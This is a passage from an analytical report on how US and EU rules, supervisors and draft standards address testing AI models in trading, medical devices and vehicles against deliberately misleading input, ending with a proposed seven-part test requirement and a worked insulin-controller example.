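A bank that trades also has to manage the risk that its models are wrong. The main American guidance on this was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 and replaced on 17 April 2026 with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its own version of SR 11-7 the same day.

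The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

SR 11-7 called for evidence that a model was robust and stable, and for tests of its behaviour over a range of inputs, which a bank could have taken to include misleading market data. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced SR 11-7, omits that wording. Its examples of testing are trials on unseen data and other periods, comparisons of alternative assumptions and methods, and data quality checks.

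The new text also recommends comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes, which could eventually reveal the slow loss in the example. If performance has deteriorated, the guidance suggests considering whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. But a bank that recalibrated the model on data from the attack might fit it to the attacker's orders.

The guidance is more useful on shared weaknesses. It advises banks to assess risk across all their models, including the risk that arises when several rely on the same data or methods. A bank might then find that one false price feed could mislead both its trading model and its risk-monitoring model at the same time. But the assessment covers only the bank's own models, so it would not show whether other banks used the same feed.

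The guidance covers price-forecasting networks but not generative or agentic AI, so it excludes trading programs built on language models. In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the agency's new term for AI, following an executive order.

The OCC's supervisory framework for bank use of super intelligence covers banks' market activities. Under it, risk depends on a system's consequences rather than its technical sophistication. For example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). The framework has components on testing and cybersecurity, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that it sets no supervisory expectations for banks, so it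 does not require them to run any particular test.

### How close the rules come to a test on misleading data

Rule 15c3-5, the EU regulation's requirements for trading firms, ESMA's briefing and the Federal Reserve's guidance do not call for firms to test models against deliberately misleading market data. The EU regulation comes closest by requiring firms to plan for scenarios that include the "loss or alteration of critical data" and to test these plans every year.

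A hacked price feed, like the one Nehemya and colleagues imagined, would fit that description. The plan covers matters such as shutting down the algorithm, moving to a backup site and managing open orders. The firm does not have to measure how badly the model would trade before anyone noticed the false prices.

Firms must also run penetration tests and vulnerability scans every year. These could reveal a way to break into the price feed, but a rival can mislead a model by placing orders, without breaking in.

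The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's cybersecurity law for finance, has applied since January 2025 and requires a more demanding kind of test. Better Regulation's *Article 17 Algorithmic trading* (2023) reproduces the amended MiFID II text, which ties the testing of trading systems to DORA. All firms under DORA's full testing rules need a programme of ordinary tests, such as vulnerability scans and source code reviews. Larger or more critical firms selected by the authorities must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years.

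In a threat-led test, specialists first study who might attack the firm and how. A "red team" then uses those attackers' methods against the live systems behind the firm's critical functions, usually without the defending staff knowing. The team can change its methods as it learns about the defences, much as an adaptive attacker does in a test of a machine-learning model.

A red team that gained access to the price feed could alter the data and record what the model tried to buy or sell. DORA does not require this, and a team working on live systems would probably stop before the false prices caused real trades. The team also could not lawfully place deceptive orders on a public exchange to see how the model reacted, because that would be market manipulation, so a firm would have to test this in a simulated market.

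### Laws against deceiving the market

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing, defined as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution, in US futures markets. For shares, US authorities rely on broader bans on manipulation and fraud. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also prohibits spreading information that the sender knew, or should have known, was false, which could cover fabricated news aimed at a trading program.

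An attacker might compute orders that will mislead a model and be content for other traders to accept them. The American definition of spoofing may not apply, because the attacker does not intend to cancel the orders, though the broader bans still might. The EU wording fits more easily because it depends on the signal the orders give. However, the two Norwegian day traders who took advantage of a pricing program won their case under earlier law, so a court may not treat exploiting a predictable algorithm as manipulation.

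Intent is also hard to establish when an algorithm arrives at spoofing-like orders by itself, as in the experiment by Goldblum and colleagues. MiFID II partly avoids this problem by requiring firms to ensure that their trading systems cannot be used for market abuse.

EU firms must monitor their own and their clients' orders for signs of manipulation, with alerts by the end of the next trading day. The monitoring is meant to catch manipulators who trade through the firm. Firms do not have to look for outsiders who mislead their models, and usually could not identify them, because public order-book data do not name the traders. Exchanges and regulators have that information, but a prosecution can take years, as Coscia's did.

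### Supervisors on AI trading

ESMA's non-binding briefing has the most specific recent advice. According to the briefing, some firms use neural networks, reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human intervention. ESMA expects firms to consider the full range of possible signals when setting order limits. To do that well, a firm would need to know how extreme a signal false data could produce, but ESMA does not ask firms to test this.

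According to the briefing, firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The briefing also notes that algorithmic trading does not currently count as a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. MiFID II does not treat trading as algorithmic if software only alerts a trader to an opportunity and the trader then places the order without an algorithm. A misleading forecast could therefore lead to a trade that none of the algorithmic trading controls cover.

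In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models might identify and exploit weaknesses in other firms' trading strategies, moving prices in the process. It also warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and act alike under stress. The committee did not set a test for either danger.

Other supervisors have mostly relied on existing rules or gathered information. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it does not plan special rules for AI, and in August 2025 it published a review of algorithmic trading controls at a group of firms. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, published a fact-finding report in March 2025 that listed malicious use of AI among the risks to capital markets. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive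 technology with investors. CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that existing duties still apply when they use AI.

### Whether hard limits are enough

Hard limits are very useful in practice because they do not depend on knowing why an algorithm went wrong. A cap on total orders works against a typing error, obsolete code or an attacker. It is also easy to check: a tester can submit an oversized order and see whether the system rejects it. A robust accuracy figure is harder to verify because it depends on the tester's choice of attack.

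A firm that trades its own money also has a strong incentive to fix or retire a model that rivals can easily fool. But it may reasonably decide that a defence costs more than the manipulation, since the kind of accuracy loss that Nehemya and colleagues measured after retraining could eliminate a strategy's profit. If such a firm accepts a slow loss of $6,000 a day, its owners bear most of the harm.

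This argument is weaker when a manager trades for clients. Members of a pension fund may bear the loss without knowing that the model was manipulated, and the manager has less reason to look for a small shortfall. A limit on the size of each order does not protect members from losses spread across thousands of slightly bad trades.

Firm-level controls offer even less protection when many firms react to the same signal. Suppose 200 firms use similar models, and a false headline leads each to sell $5 million of shares, well within its own limits, for a total of $1 billion. Each firm's controls have worked as designed, and no firm can see the total in advance. A circuit breaker responds to the combined effect, but only after prices have fallen far enough to trigger it, and investors who sold before the halt normally have to bear their losses.

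Tighter limits would reduce the total but also restrict genuine trading, including purchases that might steady the price. Testing the models could show how many of them react to the same false signal, which order limits cannot do. Requiring such tests is therefore most justified for models that share a supplier, a news feed or a method. A supervisor is better placed than any single firm to compare the results.

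## Cross-sector AI standards and the missing parts of a test requirement

The public rules for medical devices, vehicles and trading do not require anyone to measure how often an attacker can mislead a model. The EU AI Act, which covers many sectors, comes closer because its Article 15 names adversarial examples. The article applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category based mainly on a system's purpose. It leaves the measurements to technical standards, most of which European committees are still writing.

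### What Article 15 demands

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13 of the Act, the instructions must also give the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and any known circumstances that could affect that level. Neither article requires providers to report robust accuracy, so a hospital might still be unable to compare how two heart monitors handle altered traces.

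Paragraph 4 of the article covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and lists backup systems as one possible remedy. It also covers systems that keep learning after sale, whose biased outputs could influence their later inputs. The second provision would apply to an insulin controller that tunes its settings on past glucose readings. It does not clearly apply to a controller with fixed settings, although the insulin changes the next reading in both cases.

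Paragraph 5 requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including poisoning and adversarial examples.

This wording is broader than the duty in EU device law to prevent unauthorised access. A person who directs radio waves at an electrode wire is trying to alter the software's output without gaining access to it. But a provider could still argue that a sensor that accurately measures a false signal has no vulnerability to exploit, and patients who doctor their own ECGs for an insurance claim may not count as third parties.

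*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes of a changed output, much as the two paragraphs do. A slow false drift in glucose readings could fall under either paragraph, because the provider may not know whether an ageing sensor or an attacker caused it.

The article contains no perturbation budget, test method or pass mark. It requires the Commission to work with specialist measurement bodies to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. This requirement does not mention cybersecurity, the heading that covers adversarial examples, but the Commission could still include them under the "other relevant performance metrics" that the article allows.

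### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Because the standards were late, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the application of Article 15. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records a vote of 423 to 57 for the changes, with 174 abstentions.

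Older products get a further exemption. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a heart monitor in July 2028, it can keep selling identical units for years without meeting Article 15. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. The recital explaining this rule does not mention retraining, so a provider and a regulator could disagree about whether retraining the network counts as a significant change.

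### Which of the three sectors the article reaches

Two annexes determine which systems are high-risk. Annex I lists EU product laws in two sections, and Annex III lists stand-alone uses.

*Annex I*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists medical devices in Section A. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. An automated insulin controller meets both conditions. The 2026 amendments exclude AI that only assists users or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An app that charts past glucose readings might therefore be exempt, but one that recommends doses probably would not be.

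Article 15 does not apply to cars and drones because they are in Section B, to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle and aviation laws. Under the European Union's amending text, those rules are expected to include corresponding requirements "in due course". The text does set a deadline of 2 August 2028 for industrial machinery, which it moved from Section A to Section B.

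Annex III includes recruitment, personal credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading. It also includes safety components used in managing road traffic, which most naturally means traffic control systems, not the software that drives a car. The 2026 amendments left the list unchanged.

Healthcare is therefore the only one of the three sectors that Article 15 reaches directly, and even that could change. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those cases. EU device law does not name adversarial examples, which is a good argument for keeping Article 15 in full. The amending text also includes vulnerability to attack among the AI-specific risks that the Act adds to product law.

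The other, larger possible change is the reform of medical device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025, which would move devices to Section B. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, AI devices would no longer have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could add specific rules later. The proposal aims to reduce the burden on manufacturers, and Parliament and the Council decide on it jointly, according to the European Parliament (2025).

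Parliament's public health committee has since adopted its own version, which largely keeps the original proposal, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. If the move to Section B becomes law, Article 15 will not directly apply to any of the three sectors.

The amendments also confirm that products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products, can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This does not help makers of medical devices, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

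### The draft cybersecurity standard

The European Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the missing detail. Its *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for standards, with robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

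The draft European cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers adversarial examples. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft from May 2026, has a chapter on verification and testing. Its clauses include "Adversarial testing", "Attacker knowledge assumptions", "Life cycle triggers" and "Acceptance criteria". The free sample gives only the titles of these clauses, so readers who haven't bought the full text cannot tell whether the acceptance criteria are numbers or instructions for providers to choose their own.

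The public pages include the definitions and a scope statement that the standard will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal. An adversarial example is defined as containing "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input". This covers the barely visible changes to heart traces, but not the false glucose readings of up to 499 mg/dL in the experiments by Elnawawy and colleagues. The definition of model evasion has no size limit, so it covers both. A tester who read only the definition of an adversarial example could leave out the larger and more dangerous changes.

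The draft also excludes conventional cybersecurity. For an insulin controller, checking who sent a glucose reading is conventional security, while the model's response to a forged reading is specific to AI. A provider needs both, but the security team and the AI team could each assume that the other has dealt with forged readings. Carmakers have a similar problem with their safety and security files.

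One of the four principles for applying the draft allows providers to use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if they justify the choice in their technical documentation. This is useful because some techniques do not work for every model. Lin and Hong, for example, could certify recurrent networks only for short sequences, so providers might be unable to meet a rule requiring the same kind of proof for a full ECG.

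A provider could use the same principle to avoid an expensive test, for example by arguing that it could not reasonably obtain an attack tailored to its own defence. That argument is getting weaker as AI agents become better at designing such attacks, but its success would depend on how closely the assessor examined it.

Another principle is that the draft's measures cannot guarantee protection against every attack. The draft is for high-risk systems but can also be used for others, so a carmaker or trading firm could adopt it voluntarily.

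The draft went to national standards bodies on 7 May 2026 for comment and a vote, and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have temporarily allowed AI standards to skip the usual final vote if they pass this earlier one, with comments held over for the next edition. If CEN and CENELEC use this procedure for prEN 18282, a national body could point out a vague acceptance criterion and the criterion could still appear in the first edition. Publication alone would not give the presumption of compliance, because the Commission would still have to cite the standard.

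### The robustness standard and its new number

The robustness standard is much further behind. Until this year, prEN 18229-2 covered both robustness and accuracy, but the committee has since divided the series differently. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards service, gave Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. Accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness is Part 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives a start date of 4 August 2026 for both and lists no draft for robustness.

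Some documents still use the old number. DIN's page for Part 2 has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary about transparency. A robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also refers to prEN 18229-2 as the future standard on accuracy and robustness. A manufacturer that relied on that guide and ordered Part 2 could receive a document on transparency.

Article 15 begins to apply to medical devices almost exactly two years after the start of Part 5. In that time, the committee has to write the standard and put it to national bodies, the Commission has to decide whether to cite it, and manufacturers need time to run the tests. Without a cited standard, a provider and its assessor would have to decide for themselves what level of robustness is "appropriate".

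The amendments do at least recognise that signals require particular expertise. They assign codes to the types of AI a notified body can assess, including one for systems that process signal and audio data. The body assessing a heart monitor might need both that code and the one for medical devices. The codes describe the assessor's competence but do not prescribe a test.

### International and other documents

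The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) gives an overview of assessment methods. Part 2 covers formal methods, such as bound propagation, which prove properties mathematically. The draft of Part 3 covers statistical methods, which can explore a wide range of inputs.

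These documents could help a tester choose a method, but their stated subject is how to assess a network, not what result it must achieve. Statistical sampling can estimate how often noise will cause an error, but neither it nor a fuzz test with random noise can replace a search for the worst case.

NIST AI 100-2, the US taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, is most useful for describing the attacker. It supplies common terms for attackers' goals, knowledge and capabilities, so two laboratories can at least state that they tested against the same kind of attacker. It is voluntary and sets no pass marks.

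ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, has published EN 304 223 on baseline security for AI models and systems. The standard covers a system from design to retirement and includes security testing before release, but it does not set a perturbation budget for an ECG or a limit on dose errors. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards supporting the AI Act, so following EN 304 223 does not give a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

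### Seven parts of a testable requirement

A requirement is testable if two competent laboratories would run much the same test and agree on whether the system passed. For an attack on a time-series model, it needs seven parts:

- attacker: what the person wants, knows and can reach, such as a stranger with a radio transmitter or a rival with a trading account;
- permitted changes: which signals the attacker can alter, by how much, and which physical or market limits apply;
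- duration: how long the attack lasts and whether the attacker can choose when to start, since a navigation filter may resist for ten seconds but fail within two minutes;
- forbidden outcome: the harm that the system must prevent, such as low blood sugar, a car leaving its lane or a loss above a set amount;
- attack strength: how hard the testers have to try, including the methods, the number of attempts and whether they tailor the attack to the defence;
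- acceptance criterion: how many failures the system may have in how many trials, and with what statistical confidence;
- retest trigger: which changes to the model, the sensor or the known attacks require a new test.

If one part is missing, a provider can meet the requirement without making the system safer. For example, a carmaker could stop each test after ten seconds if the requirement sets no duration, or use the weakest published attack if it sets no minimum attack strength.

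The table shows how fully public rules and guidance in the three sectors specify each part of a test requirement for deliberately misleading input. "Left to the developer" means a text calls for the manufacturer or firm to decide. "Absent" means no public text covered here calls for that part. Standards that are for sale may contain more.

| Part | Medical devices | Road vehicles and drones | Algorithmic trading |
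|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Specified for network attacks, left to the developer for sensor attacks | Left to the developer | Left to the developer for break-ins, absent for misleading orders |
| Permitted changes | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Absent |
| Duration | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Forbidden outcome | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Specified for disorderly trading, absent for slow losses |
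| Attack strength | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Absent |
| Acceptance criterion | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Absent |
| Retest trigger | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Specified for substantial updates |

Some of these entries credit the rules with more than they require. The network attacker in the medical column comes from FDA guidance, which is not binding. The UN's vehicle cybersecurity rules list threats such as spoofed messages but let the manufacturer decide what equipment and skill to assume the attacker has. EU trading firms must retest an algorithm after a substantial update, but the test does not have to include misleading data.

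Leaving part of a test requirement to the developer can be reasonable, because a manufacturer knows its product better than a regulator does, and an assessor can reject a poor choice. But the assessor needs something to compare that choice with, and manufacturers seldom publish the choices they make.

The test requirements in all three sectors omit duration, probably because fuzz tests and penetration tests do not need it. Duration matters much more for a system in a closed loop.

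### An insulin requirement worked back from the harm

Most published experiments make a small change to the signal and measure the resulting errors. A safety requirement can instead be set by working back from the harm to the largest tolerable error. In the earlier example, an insulin controller holds the measured glucose at 110 mg/dL while its sensor reads too high. If the patient's true glucose must stay above 70 mg/dL, any sustained sensor bias must stay below 40 mg/dL.

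This simplified calculation assumes that the error is constant, the controller hits its target exactly, and the patient does not eat or exercise. It also treats the whole margin as available to the attacker, although ordinary errors use up part of it. A sensor that reads 20% high, which the US accuracy rule allows, shows 84 mg/dL when the true level is 70. That leaves 26 mg/dL before the reading reaches 110.

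Now suppose the patient's glucose regularly dips 15 mg/dL (an invented figure) below its overnight average. The average then has to stay at 85 or above. A sensor that reads 20% high would show an average of 85 as 102, leaving an attacker a margin of 8. Under the simple calculation, that margin would have been five times as large.

A limit on sustained bias can also miss a short attack. A crude controller might immediately give one unit of insulin for every 40 mg/dL above a target of 110. If the patient's true glucose is 110 but an attacker sends a single reading of 230, the controller gives three units. If each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, one unit alone would bring it down to 70. Yet the false reading adds a bias of only 10 mg/dL when averaged over the 12 readings in an hour. Real controllers limit and spread their corrections, but an attacker may be able to find a sequence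 that gets around those limits. It is safer to test for the forbidden outcome itself, in a simulation that includes the patient's body.

The tolerable error of 40 mg/dL also differs from the perturbation budget, which describes what the attacker can do rather than what the patient can withstand. If interference at the sensor could shift a reading by no more than 5 mg/dL, even the margin of 8 mg/dL might be enough. If an intruder on the data link can send any value, the system has to reject the forged message or cap the total insulin.

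A complete requirement might read as follows, with invented values:

- attacker: a malicious app on the patient's phone that can change readings after the phone has verified their origin, written by someone who has the controller's code;
- permitted changes: any value between 40 and 400 mg/dL;
- duration: up to eight hours overnight, with the attacker choosing when to start and stop;
- forbidden outcome: true glucose below 70 mg/dL;
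- attack strength: testers tailor the attack to the controller and its alarms, and may practise on 10,000 simulated nights before the test;
- acceptance criterion: no failures in 300 independent simulated nights;
- retest trigger: any change to the model, the insulin limits or the type of sensor, or the publication of a stronger attack.

Some patients would fall below 70 on an ordinary night, so the testers would also have to run each night with true readings and count only the failures that the attack added.

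If none of the 300 nights ends in failure, the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. One failure would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%. The limit applies only to the attack the testers tried, on patients like those they simulated, so a better attack could still succeed every night.

The nights also have to be independent. Suppose the testers simulated 12 patients for 25 nights each, and each patient either always resisted the attack or always failed under it. They would have 12 independent results, not 300, and the upper limit would be about 22%. This is a realistic concern because vulnerability differed greatly between patients in the glucose experiments. A test with 300 different simulated patients would provide much better evidence from the same number of nights.

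### Whether to fix numerical thresholds

The main argument for a fixed threshold is that it makes results comparable. If all manufacturers had to use the same attack and limit, a hospital could compare their products and a regulator could refuse the worst ones. A fixed threshold also stops manufacturers from choosing their own pass mark.

Device rules already set such numbers for the accuracy of glucose sensors and for resistance to radio interference. The numbers do not guarantee safety, but they keep out products that fall far short.

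*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) gives the main reason to doubt that one number could work for AI in general. It argues that robustness depends on which aspect of performance must stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it operates. The right test depends on the use case, the data and the model. A limit of 0.01 mV makes sense for an ECG but not for a share price. Even among ECG devices, a limit that suits a rhythm monitor could hide an error in one that detects heart attacks.

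The paper adds that the Commission requested a range of technical options for providers to choose from, but that the planned standards lack this detail because they try to cover every sector. It proposes several layers of standards that take account of context.

A threshold can also mislead buyers, who may read a pass as proof of security. Once a test is public, manufacturers will train their models to pass it, and a model trained against one attack at one strength may remain weak against others. The damage would be worse if manufacturers relied on the threshold instead of searching for weaknesses themselves.

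Attack methods also become outdated quickly, while standards take years to write. The Commission requested its AI Act standards in 2023, and the separate project on robustness began only in August 2026. If a committee had specified an attack at the start, researchers might have found several better ones before anyone had to test with it. A manufacturer could then pass by testing against an attack that no competent attacker would choose.

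These objections are stronger against some numbers than others. A limit on harm, such as keeping true glucose above 70, depends on the human body and will change slowly. The distance a car can drift before it leaves its lane will also change slowly. The list of attacks and the effort testers put into them will need frequent revision. A standard for one type of product could fix the harm limit and the number of trials, and refer to a separate list of attacks that experts update every year. This would fit the layered approach in *Lost in Vagueness*.

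Frequent updates to the attack list would make results from different years harder to compare. A controller that passed in 2028 might have faced weaker attacks than one that failed in 2030. Laboratories could state which version of the list they used with each result and rerun the newest attacks on a sample of older devices. They would need access to those devices and their software, as well as funding for the tests.
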